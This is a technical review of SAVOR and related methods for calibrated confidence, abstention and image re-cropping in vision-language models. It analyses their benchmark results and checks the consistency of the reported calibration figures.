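The worst case is a group in which every rollout abstains. All eight get the same reward, apart from any differences in stated confidence, so there is no evidence in the group that answering would have earned more. These groups therefore can't correct a model that has stopped trying a question it could now answer. SAVOR's penalty for drifting from the initial model may pull it back somewhat, but other methods have had similar problems. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several findings that models trained to abstain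 collapse into a narrow, cautious range of answer rates. One analysis it cites, by Che and colleagues, attributes this to the disappearance of both the reward signal and the pull toward the initial model.

Ding and colleagues don't report how often SAVOR abstains, so we can't tell from its results whether this happened. Removing the abstention reward from InternVL3-8B lowered the score on MMHal-Bench from 4.85 to 4.35, the largest drop on this benchmark in the ablation. Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that "unknown" is the right answer to many of the benchmark's prompts. F1 on POPE fell only from 92.4% to 92.3%, and ECE rose only from 0.085 to 0.088. The abstention reward therefore seems to help with open questions but contribute almost nothing to calibration.

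The system can also withhold an answer that a trained SAVOR model chose to give. When the model's stated confidence is below 0.5, the system takes a second look at part of the image, and if the new confidence is also below 0.5, it replaces the answer with "I am not sure." This rule is not part of the training reward, and a user could change the threshold at any time.

### Leaving the decision to a separate estimator

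Zhang and colleagues argue that a threshold applied outside the model may be enough to decide when it should decline to answer. Their method, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), first trains a model with GRPO to answer correctly, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A separate estimator then scores each answer, and the system withholds answers that score below the threshold.

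Of the four estimators tested, two matter most for the results. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how far they differ in meaning. The other, a probe, is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Training the probe requires answers labelled right or wrong, but running it adds little computation.

This method is compared with training a model to abstain at fixed coverage, meaning that both models answer the same share of questions. Otherwise, one model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first hallucinates less overall and the second gives more right answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

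At a fixed coverage, a method can lower the error rate by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it declines 20 questions, 15 of which it used to get wrong. That leaves 25 errors in 80 answers, or 31%. If training also corrects five more answers than it spoils, 20 errors remain, or 25%. (The numbers are ours, but the split is theirs.)

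Zhang and colleagues applied this split to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the starting model had got wrong. Using semantic entropy to choose which questions the starting model should decline gave 84.6% at the same coverage, so TruthRL's advantage came from better answers and not from learning which questions to decline.

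The next table gives error rates averaged over three language models and three sets of factual questions. In each row, all methods answer the same share of questions as the abstention-trained model. R-Tuning is supervised training on "I don't know" labels, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning method whose rewards for abstaining adapt during training.

| Method trained to abstain | Its error rate | Starting model with a probe | TAPS with a probe |
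|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL is less certain. Across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average overall. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS's error rate was 5.05 points lower. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points higher.

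The stronger argument for TAPS is that users can control coverage by moving the threshold. The three versions of TruthRL earned −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining, so by the general rule they should answer when p exceeds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively (our derivation). Their coverage should therefore differ noticeably unless very few questions fall between 0.25 and 0.75, but it varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. The version with the highest threshold should also get at most 25% of its answers wrong, yet its error rate was between 29% and 39% in six of the nine settings. So a reward can have the right break-even point in theory without producing a model that answers according to it.

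A threshold can't restore that control once a model has learned to abstain, because it can only withhold more answers. The same would apply to SAVOR. If the model writes "I am not sure.", a user willing to accept more risk has no answer to recover.

TAPS is an alternative to the abstention reward more than to the calibration reward. Its estimator can be any confidence signal, and Zhang and colleagues list the calibration training of Damani and colleagues as one option. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy training often weakened a model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe refitted after training held up better. A calibration reward might prevent this weakening.

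None of these experiments included images, and all the questions had known answers, so they test whether an estimator can predict a model's mistakes but not whether it can detect questions that can't be answered from the evidence. MM-AQA offers some evidence that confidence can help with this for images, since simple confidence thresholds did better there than ordinary prompting. However, Kim and colleagues found no signal inside InstructBLIP that separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance.

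SAVOR's results match part of the TAPS argument. On the adversarial POPE questions, accuracy-only training lowered InternVL3-8B's AUROC from 0.645 to 0.588, so its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well. But the training also made the model more accurate, so the error rate among its most confident 90% of answers still fell from 12.8% to 10.8%. SAVOR reached an error rate of 6.2% on the same measure, with an AUROC of 0.864. Ding and colleagues used only the accuracy-trained model's stated confidence, so it is unclear how much of SAVOR's lead a separate estimator, such as a probe, could have closed.

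## Does looking at the image again help an unsure model?

A model that writes "I am not sure" gives no answer even when the picture contains one. Before responding this way, it can try the question again using an enlarged part of the image. SAVOR uses the model's stated confidence to decide when to do this.

### How the second look works

1. The model answers from the whole image and states its confidence.
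2. If the confidence is at least 0.5, the system returns the answer and stops.
3. If it is lower, the system finds the smallest rectangle that holds at least 10% of the model's attention. Attention here means the weights that set how strongly each part of the image influenced the words of the answer.
4. The system enlarges this rectangle and puts the question to the same model again.
5. If the new confidence is at least 0.5, the system returns the new answer. Otherwise it returns "I am not sure."

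Suppose a user asks how many boats are on the horizon. If the model answers "two" with a confidence of 0.8, the user gets "two" after one pass. If its confidence is 0.4, the system enlarges a strip of the horizon and the model answers again. If it then answers "three" with a confidence of 0.7, the user gets "three". If its confidence in the second answer is only 0.3, the user gets "I am not sure."

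The system never combines the two answers. If the model answers "two" both times with a confidence of 0.45, the system abstains, even though the agreement is some evidence that "two" is correct.

The crop is also small. If we divide an image into ten equal rectangles, at least one must hold at least 10% of the attention, so the smallest rectangle that holds 10% covers at most about a tenth of the image (our derivation).

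### What a crop can and can't add

Cropping gives small objects more resolution. LLaVA uses 576 tokens for an image, so a tenth of the picture gets about 58. If that tenth is cropped and enlarged, it can get up to 576 (our calculation).

Looking again should help most with large photos, which models shrink before processing. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a detail 50 pixels wide in a 45-megapixel photo is only about 15 pixels wide at the 3.8-megapixel limit of Claude Haiku 5.5. A crop from the original photo restores the lost pixels.

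The crop has to be in the right place to help much, though. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.4% of questions about objects' attributes correctly without a crop, 71.4% with a random crop and 68.7% with a crop of the centre. With a crop chosen using a signal from the model itself, it answered 85.2% correctly. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) likewise found that enlarging a random region fixed few of the errors that a well-aimed zoom corrected.

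SAVOR relies on attention to choose where to crop, and an unsure model may have attended to the wrong region. A wrong crop can still be informative. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a model shifted its belief toward other regions after seeing a wrong crop. But SAVOR stops after one crop, so it can't use that information to search again.

Other questions need the whole scene. A close-up of the umbrella doesn't show whether the dogs are to its left. In *Look Where It Counts*, a crop drawn tightly around the correct objects gave 72.4% accuracy on questions of relative position, compared with 80.3% for the model-selected crop.

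Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Again*, reduce this problem by showing the model the whole image alongside the crop. In SAVOR's equations, the model receives only the crop. The crops in *Learning to Look Again* are also larger, covering about 32% of the image on average. *UI-Zoomer* (2026), a method for locating buttons and other elements on a screen, zooms only when the model is uncertain and sets the crop size by how much the model's sampled predictions disagree.

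### How often SAVOR looks again

Ding and colleagues report that the second look runs on 14.2% of prompts and raises latency by 16.5%. By our calculation, each second look takes about 1.16 times as long as an ordinary answer, so looking again at every prompt would more than double the latency.

Letting an unsure model look at the image again reportedly leaves three kinds of failure: questions that need knowledge from outside the image, questions about how several things are arranged, and language priors that contradict the image. The second look, an enlarged crop, can't supply outside knowledge and may remove the context that spatial questions need. When language priors contradict the image, the model may be confident in its wrong answer, so the second look may never run.

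The threshold of 0.5 is also odd for yes/no questions. A calibrated model that picks the more likely answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so it would never look again. If a model gives some answers calibrated confidences below 0.5, swapping "yes" and "no" on those answers would make more than half of them right without a second look (our derivation). Removing the second look lowered F1 on POPE by 1.9 points, so the second look presumably ran on some of these questions. Swapping the low-confidence answers would be a useful baseline for it.

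It is also unclear whether confidence in the second answer is well calibrated. Ding and colleagues describe training on whole images. ECE is 0.085 both with and without the second look, which suggests they calculated it from the first answers only.

### Looking again with a limit on errors

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a limit, such as 10%, on the share of the system's asserted claims that can be false, and the system sets a threshold to stay within that limit. There is a 10% chance that the threshold is too lenient, because the system sets it from a limited sample.

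Each claim is scored by how much more likely the model is to produce its words when given the image than when given a black rectangle. A claim based only on the language prior should score near zero. The researchers then test 17 thresholds, fixed in advance, on a sample of claims already labelled true or false. For each threshold, they count the claims that score above it and how many of those are false, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate.

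The system uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the user's limit. If no threshold qualifies, it abstains on everything. The bounds are strict because, with 17 thresholds tested, one could easily pass by luck. Even if none of the accepted claims is false, the system needs at least 49 accepted claims to certify a limit of 10%, and 101 for a limit of 5% (our calculation).

The system takes a second look at claims with borderline scores. It scores each of these claims on five overlapping crops of the image and keeps the highest score from the crops and the whole image. This can raise the scores of both true and false claims but never lower them, so a threshold set from first-look scores is too low. When Xu and colleagues kept the old threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in all 300 random splits of their data. Setting the threshold from scores that include the second look fixes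 this.

SAVOR may have the same problem, because it applies a threshold of 0.5 to both answers. Answers that fail the first time, including wrong ones, get another chance to pass. A user could address this by running the whole two-step procedure on labelled questions and using the results to set the threshold.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled claims and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, so it does not cover medical scans if the threshold was set on holiday photographs. Xu and colleagues used one claim per image because claims about the same image are not independent. The rules for the second look, including which scores count as borderline, must also not depend on the labelled sample. The limit applies to the error rate across all asserted claims, so the rate for one kind of claim can exceed it.

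The main test used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3,000 claims that an object was present in a photograph. The table shows what share of the claims the system could assert under each limit on its error rate. The error rate stayed within the limit in every split.

| Second look | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14% | 23% | 28% |
| On every claim | 7% | 22% | 41% |
| On borderline claims only | 6% | 32% | 42% |

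With a limit of 10%, looking at the image again only for borderline claims let the system assert 32% of claims, versus 22% when it rechecked all of them. Rechecking only borderline claims also took about two extra passes per claim instead of five. Rechecking every claim raised the scores of more false claims, which raised the threshold. With a limit of 5%, neither method helped. Part of the loss from rechecking only borderline claims came from testing seven definitions of "borderline", which requires stricter bounds. With equally strict bounds, the system could assert only 4% of claims without rechecking.

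The method also worked on the model's own claims. LLaVA wrote 1,563 captions, and the researchers checked one object from each. Of these objects, 20.6% were not in the image. With a limit of 10%, the system could assert 34% of the claims with a second look and 24% without one.

For claims about left and right, the score was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.574, because blacking out the image affects "left of" and "right of" equally. Comparing the image with its mirror image raised the AUROC to 0.765. For counts, colours, relative size and "above" or "below", the score was also near chance, and nothing the researchers tried helped. For those claims, the system can stay within the limit only by abstaining.

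### Extra computation in CDRL

Du and colleagues use confidence differently after CDRL training. For every question, the model samples eight answers, and each gets a vote weighted by its confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro adds its own probabilities for the candidates, then writes a critique, and the model answers again in response. Finally, the model produces another answer by comparing its word probabilities for the original image and a noisy copy. The method adds all of these to one tally and selects the answer with the highest total.

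Every question goes through every step, although the paper's introduction describes the method as routing questions to different steps by confidence. Confidence affects only the weight of each of the eight votes, and probably not by much. In the paper's illustration, a confident answer scores 17.3 and an unsure one 15.2, so the confident vote counts for only 14% more. By our calculation, differences of that size can change the result only when the vote is tied.

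Adding the test-time procedure to CDRL training raised accuracy on MathVision from 26.4% to 42.4%. The paper gives an overall score of 38.0% for the procedure without training. This is probably a misprint, because it equals the score on open questions alone, and the multiple-choice score was higher, at 43.0%. We estimate the overall score at about 40.5%, based on the mix of question types implied by the other rows. By that estimate, CDRL training adds about two points with the procedure and more than three without it, so there is no sign that training makes the procedure more useful.

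Much of the gain seems to come from Gemini. On a smaller version of MathVision, a plain majority vote scored 27.7%. The full procedure scored 32.6% when Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted as its own expert and 43.8% when Gemini was the expert.

### Learning when and where to zoom

SAVOR crops by a fixed rule, but a model can also learn to crop through reinforcement learning. *CropVLM* (2025) trains a small model with GRPO to choose one crop for each question. The reward depends on how well a second model answers when it receives both the crop and the full image, so the training needs no labelled bounding boxes.

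In other systems, the model that answers the question can also request crops. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), many of these systems' failures come from choosing the wrong region, and models are much less certain about a crop's coordinates than about ordinary words. The paper's training method therefore tries alternative crops at the points where the model is most uncertain.

Zooming in on the right region doesn't always correct a model's answer. Lin and colleagues edited a street photo so that a woman held a TV remote instead of a smartphone. DeepEyes, a model trained with reinforcement learning to zoom, zoomed in on the whole remote but still called it a smartphone. When it received only the crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". The language prior or the model's own earlier text had apparently overridden what the crop showed.

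A reward for the final answer can't correct this habit on ordinary photos, where "smartphone" is usually right. Lin and colleagues instead trained the model on several versions of each photo with different correct answers, and gave a right answer more credit when the model also got the other versions right. The model answered every version correctly for 63.3% of photos, compared with 59.3% under standard GRPO. The extra credit made the model misread the object less often, but it didn't make the model zoom in on the object more often.

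Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, reward the decision to crop. For each crop, they measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer without the crop, with the crop, and with random patches of the same size in its place. A crop receives a bonus if it beats both alternatives and the final answer is right. Every other crop receives a penalty of 0.05. Before reinforcement learning, only 10% to 12% of crops beat both alternatives.

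The next table compares two models trained from the same starting point and tested on V*, a benchmark of small visual details.

| Reward | Accuracy | Crops per question | Crops that didn't beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Final answer and useful crops | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

Both models cropped about equally often, so the gain came from using crops better rather than making more of them. The last column favours the second model, because that model's reward used the same test. In a more independent check, the researchers made each model answer after its first crop. The first model was then 1.1 points less accurate than when it answered immediately, and the second was 6.8 points more accurate.

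### Does a confidence trigger beat looking at random?

A second look can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose it corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability h. If the first answer is right with probability p, the expected gain in accuracy is r(1 − p) − hp, which is positive only when p is below r/(r + h) (our derivation).

Zhu and colleagues' system corrected 35.6% of InternVL2.5-8B's wrong answers and made 5.4% of its right ones wrong. If a second look always had these rates, it would help only when p, the chance that the first answer is right, was below about 0.87. The next table applies these rates to a hypothetical model that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, but only 35% of the 142 it is least confident about.

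| Questions given a second look | Change in right answers |
|---|---|
| The 142 least confident | +30 |
| 142 chosen at random | −2 |
| All 1,000 | −13 |

The numbers are only an illustration, but measuring the value of a confidence trigger requires these comparisons. Ding and colleagues tested SAVOR with and without the second look, but not with a second look on every prompt or on a random 14.2% of prompts.

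None of the experiments described above makes the full comparison. Xu and colleagues came closest, since they compared looking again at borderline claims with looking again at all of them. But they used a score from an untrained model, rather than a stated confidence, to decide when to look again, and they did not test looking again at random claims at the same rate.

Zhu and colleagues did include a random control, although their method uses supervised training and no stated confidence. They trained a small network to decide when and where to crop, using examples of crops that had made the right answer more likely. It cropped 59.3% of the time and reached 71.6% accuracy on four benchmarks. The same network trained on random labels cropped 60.2% of the time and reached 64.0%. Random labels disrupt both where and when the network crops, so the 7.6-point difference doesn't show how much timing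 alone matters.

To test whether SAVOR needs its calibration reward, a better control than random second looks would be the accuracy-only model, with its threshold set to trigger a second look on the same share of prompts. An ordinary model's confidence may also beat chance, so beating random looks would not show that the reward is needed. When both models look again equally often, only their ranking of answers by confidence affects which prompts they choose. SAVOR's much higher AUROC on the adversarial POPE questions suggests that it would choose better prompts for a second look. The gain in correct answers would also depend on how often a crop corrects the errors SAVOR finds.

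## How far do object and attribute errors fall, and why?

SAVOR training reduced errors on all four hallucination benchmarks that Ding and colleagues used. But training the same models for accuracy alone produced most of that reduction, and the ablation suggests that the second look produced most of the rest. The calibration reward mainly changed the confidence numbers.

### The experiment

The main tests used two open models with about eight billion parameters each, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Ding and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed and trained a small set of weights added to the language model. During reinforcement learning, they also trained the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. The encoder therefore produces the same features for a given image as before, so any improvement must come from how the rest of the model uses them.

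The general reinforcement learning prompts came from VQAv2, GQA and A-OKVQA, three sets of questions about everyday photographs, and the hallucination prompts came from M-HalDetect and RLHF-V. The researchers removed images that also appear in a test set and retrained the competing training methods on the same prompts. Each score is a mean over three random seeds.

The accuracy-only model in the table was trained with GRPO but without the calibration reward. The paper doesn't say whether this model first learned SAVOR's output format or could take a second look.

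| Test | InternVL3-8B, untrained | Accuracy-only | SAVOR | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | Accuracy-only | SAVOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, F1 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 93.6 |
| POPE adversarial, F1 | 82.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| HallusionBench, aAcc | 56.4 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| AMBER, F1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| AMBER, CHAIR (lower is better) | 18.2 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
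| MMHal-Bench, 0 to 6 | 3.65 | 4.59 | 4.85 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 5.05 |

We calculate that accuracy-only training achieved 70% to 83% of SAVOR's improvement on every measure. SAVOR's lead is consistent but modest, at 1.5 points of F1 on POPE for both models and about 3.5 points on HallusionBench. Its lead on MMHal-Bench could easily be due to chance, because with 96 questions and grades that typically vary by two points, the standard error of one model's mean is about 0.2.

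CHAIR shows the largest relative change, with invented objects falling from 18.2% to 6.2% of the objects that InternVL3-8B mentioned. But for open-ended prompts, the accuracy reward used in training rises as CHAIR falls, and a small penalty discourages long answers. Shorter captions also tend to lower CHAIR, and InternVL3-8B writes long descriptions before this training. In *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026), 91.6% of its descriptions of AMBER's 1,004 images reached the 256-token limit. Ding and colleagues don't report caption length or Cover, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from shorter or less complete captions.

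### What happened to the confidence numbers

The next table gives the calibration results for InternVL3-8B.

| Measure | POPE adversarial, untrained | Accuracy-only | SAVOR | HallusionBench, untrained | Accuracy-only | SAVOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.085 | 0.192 | 0.288 | 0.094 |
| Brier score | 0.142 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.122 |
| AUROC | 0.645 | 0.588 | 0.864 | 0.621 | 0.565 | 0.845 |
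| Error after dropping the least confident 10% | 12.8% | 10.8% | 6.2% | 18.5% | 15.7% | 9.4% |

The AUROC rows matter most for a user who wants to know which answers to doubt. SAVOR's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on both tests, while the accuracy-only model's confidence is not much better than chance. Ding and colleagues also report that when the untrained model is asked for its confidence, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.24 on adversarial POPE and 0.21 on AMBER, and that SAVOR raises these to 0.67 and 0.63.

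The bottom row reflects both how many errors each model makes and how well its confidence finds them, and SAVOR makes fewer errors to begin with. We can partly separate these effects on adversarial POPE. The accuracy-only model's F1 of 89.2% allows at most 12.1 errors per 100 questions. After dropping ten answers, 9.7 errors remain, so at most 2.4 of the ten were wrong. SAVOR's F1 of 91.1% implies between 8.2 and 9.8 errors. Dropping ten answers leaves 5.6, so between 2.6 and 4.2 of those ten were wrong (our derivation). SAVOR's confidence was therefore better at finding errors, though the margin could be small or large.

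### Which part of SAVOR removes the errors?

The ablation on InternVL3-8B gives the best evidence on what caused the improvement.

| Version | POPE F1 | AMBER F1 | MMHal-Bench | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAVOR | 92.4 | 80.5 | 4.85 | 0.085 |
| Without the second look | 90.5 | 78.6 | 4.62 | 0.085 |
| Without the calibration reward | 91.8 | 80.1 | 4.82 | 0.268 |
| Accuracy-only GRPO | 90.9 | 78.2 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
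| Separate numerical output for confidence | 90.8 | 78.3 | 4.64 | 0.081 |
| Four rollouts per prompt instead of eight | 91.6 | 79.1 | 4.76 | 0.119 |
| Sixteen rollouts per prompt | 92.6 | 80.7 | 4.88 | 0.082 |

Without the second look, SAVOR scores about the same as accuracy-only GRPO on all three benchmarks, but its ECE stays at 0.085. Without the calibration reward, the benchmark scores hardly change, but ECE rises to 0.268. The calibration reward therefore seems to improve calibration, while the second look seems to produce most of the error reduction beyond accuracy-only GRPO. Ding and colleagues also attribute the calibration gains, but not the accuracy gains, to the calibration reward.

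*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found something similar in a language model. For a stated confidence p, its reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward in another form (our derivation). Training made the model uncertain, rather than confident, when it was wrong, without reducing its accuracy. In the beach photograph, a model trained this way might still call the blue umbrella red, but state a confidence of 0.3 instead of 0.9. The claim would still be false, but the lower confidence would help a reader decide whether to trust it.

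The calibration reward could also reduce errors indirectly, by helping the system look again when it should. The ablation offers only weak support for this. If the model without the calibration reward were overconfident, its confidence would seldom fall below 0.5, so the second look would rarely run and the POPE score should drop nearly as far as when the second look is removed. The score fell by 0.6 points without the reward, compared with 1.9 without the second look. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the second look ran in the model without the reward.

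The size of the gain from the second look is at least plausible. Raising F1 from 90.5% to 92.4% lowers the highest possible error rate from 10.5% to 8.2%. If the second look ran on 14.2% of POPE questions, as it did on prompts overall, it would need to correct about one in six of those answers, net of any it made wrong (our calculation).

Removing the second look may also have stopped SAVOR from declining to answer, because it replaces a low-confidence answer with "I am not sure" only after a second look has failed. This could explain part of the drop on MMHal-Bench, where declining is sometimes correct, but it can't explain the drop on POPE, where every question has a yes or no answer.

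The most useful missing comparison would add the second look to the accuracy-only model, since the version without the calibration reward still has SAVOR's abstention and span rewards. Another would train with the calibration reward alone, as RLCR does for text. The ablation also covers only one model and leaves out CHAIR, HallusionBench and AUROC. Small differences, such as 90.5 versus 90.9, are hard to interpret without the spread across seeds.

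### Overconfident or underconfident?

Ding and colleagues' figures suggest that the accuracy-only model is underconfident, although they describe it as systematically overconfident when it states a confidence between 0.7 and 1.0. The reported ECE is 0.272, and overconfidence alone can't push ECE above the error rate, which is at most 12.1% here.

The Brier score has the same limit (our derivation). Suppose a model states confidence c on a group of answers with accuracy a, and c is at least a. The mean squared error, (c − a)² + a(1 − a), is largest at c = 1, where it equals the group's error rate, 1 − a.

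The next table applies both limits to adversarial POPE. HA-DPO and RLHF-V are preference-tuning methods that the researchers applied to the same model.

| Training | F1 | Highest possible error rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.142 |
| HA-DPO | 88.1% | 0.135 | 0.239 | 0.160 |
| RLHF-V | 88.7% | 0.127 | 0.258 | 0.164 |
| Accuracy-only GRPO | 89.2% | 0.121 | 0.272 | 0.171 |
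| SAVOR | 91.1% | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.105 |

HA-DPO, RLHF-V and accuracy-only GRPO all exceed both limits, so if the figures are right, none of them can be simply overconfident. The GRPO figures would fit an underconfident model almost exactly. A model that is right 89% of the time and states a confidence of 0.62 on every answer has an ECE of 0.27 and a Brier score of 0.171 (our calculation).

Missing confidence fields don't explain the figures either. The researchers assign outputs without the field a confidence of 1.0 and may also count them as wrong. To reach an ECE of 0.272 this way, at least about 15% of GRPO's right answers would have to lack the field. Each such answer would add 1 to the sum of squared errors, so the Brier score would be at least 0.24, well above the reported 0.171 (our derivation). The untrained model should also omit the field most often, yet its figures are within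 both limits.

The puzzling ablation result would make sense if the model without the calibration reward was underconfident. Its confidence would often fall below 0.5, triggering the second look, which could correct errors despite the poor calibration. But the paper's reliability chart shows overconfidence. Without the raw outputs, nobody outside the project can tell whether the chart or the table is wrong.

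SAVOR's own Brier score of 0.105 is also worse than it looks. Its error rate is at most 9.8%, so stating 0.9 confidence on every answer would give a better score, 0.088 or lower. The confidence figures may describe the answers before the second look, which were probably less accurate. But even with a 12% error rate, a fixed confidence would score about as well as SAVOR (our calculation).

A simpler test shows that the HallusionBench error rates are too low for the models' accuracy on the benchmark. The untrained model got 56.4% of the questions right, so it made 43.6 errors per 100. Even if the ten least confident answers were all wrong, removing them would leave 33.6 errors among 90 answers, or 37%, but the paper reports 18.5%. For accuracy-only GRPO and SAVOR, the lowest possible rates are 27% and 24%, but the paper reports 15.7% and 9.4%. The rates for HA-DPO and RLHF-V are also lower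 than their accuracy allows. Perhaps the researchers measured confidence on an easier subset of the questions.

These problems weaken the claim that SAVOR cut ECE by two-thirds. The AUROC on adversarial POPE is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the level of the stated confidence, and the published figures don't contradict it.

### The untrained models score unusually low

The size of SAVOR's improvement also depends on its starting point. The next table compares the models' scores before training in the SAVOR experiment with those their developers reported in *InternVL3* (2025) and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). MMStar is a set of 1,500 questions about general visual ability.

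| Model and test | Untrained, SAVOR experiment | Untrained, developers | After SAVOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, POPE F1 | 85.2 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, HallusionBench | 56.4 | 49.9 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3-8B, MMHal-Bench | 3.65 | 3.61 | 4.85 |
| InternVL3-8B, MME | 1,554 | 2,415 | 1,553 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 58.5 | 61.1 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMStar | 61.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 |

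The POPE comparison is the most direct. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on the previous InternVL, describes the developers' score as the average F1 over POPE's three variants, and the SAVOR experiment covers the same three. SAVOR's gain on InternVL3-8B shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.3 when measured from the developers' figure. Accuracy-only training scores 90.9, which is no gain over that figure.

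The other rows use different protocols. Ding and colleagues report only aAcc, the most lenient of HallusionBench's three accuracies. The InternVL team's 49.9% is an average of all three, so its aAcc must be well above that. Rehman and Shafique measured 65.0% for InternVL3-8B and 73.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B on the 951 HallusionBench questions that come with an image, with both models compressed to 8 bits. Their Qwen result is higher than the 70.4% for Qwen after SAVOR training, although the question sets may differ.

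On MMHal-Bench, the InternVL team used GPT-4o as the judge and the SAVOR researchers used GPT-4. Their scores for untrained models nearly agree, so the two judges seem about equally strict. The scores after training are surprisingly high by comparison. Even with accuracy-only training, the 8B models scored 4.59 and 4.72, while the highest score in the InternVL team's table is 4.00, for GPT-4o.

The untrained InternVL3-8B in the SAVOR experiment also scores poorly on AMBER, with a CHAIR of 18.2 and an F1 of 71.5. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026) reports better scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much older model, which has a CHAIR of 8.3 and an F1 of 73.7 under the official procedure. Longer descriptions might explain InternVL3-8B's worse CHAIR score, but not its F1 if that is AMBER's standard one.

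Rehman and Shafique's results imply that the 8-bit InternVL3-8B answers about 88% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly. If the correct answer to at least half of those questions is "no", we calculate that the model's standard F1 is at least 87%, higher than SAVOR's 80.5%.

The prompt may explain some of these gaps. Rehman and Shafique compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a model can't lose points for its format. SAVOR prompts the model for reasoning, an answer and several confidences, and an untrained model may respond in a form that the scorer can't read. Training would then raise the score partly by teaching the format. But supervised fine-tuning alone raised InternVL3-8B's F1 on POPE only from 85.2 to 86.0. This counts against the explanation, though the paper doesn't report whether that baseline learned the format.

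POPE also leaves little room for further gains. Given the label errors that Neuhaus and Hein found, a model that perceived every image correctly would score an F1 of at most about 94.3% on the original labels (our calculation). SAVOR's version of Qwen3-VL-8B already scores 93.6%.

### Did attribute errors fall too?

Most of the clear evidence is about object errors, because POPE and CHAIR test only for these. Ding and colleagues report a single F1 score for AMBER, with no separate score for attributes.

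Rehman and Shafique do separate the three types for the untrained models. The table shows accuracy for the 8-bit versions.

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.2% | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.7% | 86.7% | 85.6% |

Both models answer questions about an object's presence more accurately than questions about its attributes. Attribute questions are also the most numerous (7,628 of 14,216), so they account for about 60% of InternVL3-8B's errors, compared with 23% for existence questions (our calculation).

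Suppose the untrained model in SAVOR's experiment made errors in the same proportions, and that the paper's AMBER F1 is the standard one. Correcting every existence error would then raise F1 from 71.5% to at most about 79.5% (our derivation). SAVOR reached 80.5%, so it would have had to correct some attribute or relation errors too. The accuracy-only score of 78.2% could come from correcting existence errors alone. Since the untrained score is in doubt, this is only weak evidence that attribute errors fell. AMBER scores by question type would show whether they did.

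### Evidence from other models

No one seems to have independently replicated SAVOR since its release in September 2026, and no other model trained with a calibration reward seems to have comparable results on hallucination benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues included no standard hallucination test in their evaluation of VL-Calibration. Cui and colleagues left open-ended answers to future work on RAC because such answers lack a simple right-or-wrong label.

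The most closely related method is REVERSE, which trains a model to mark doubtful content with special tokens, then go back and regenerate it. This links uncertainty to hallucination, but the training doesn't use a calibration reward. *Generate, but Verify* (2025) tests REVERSE on CHAIR, AMBER's captions, MMHal-Bench and HaloQuest, which includes questions with false premises.

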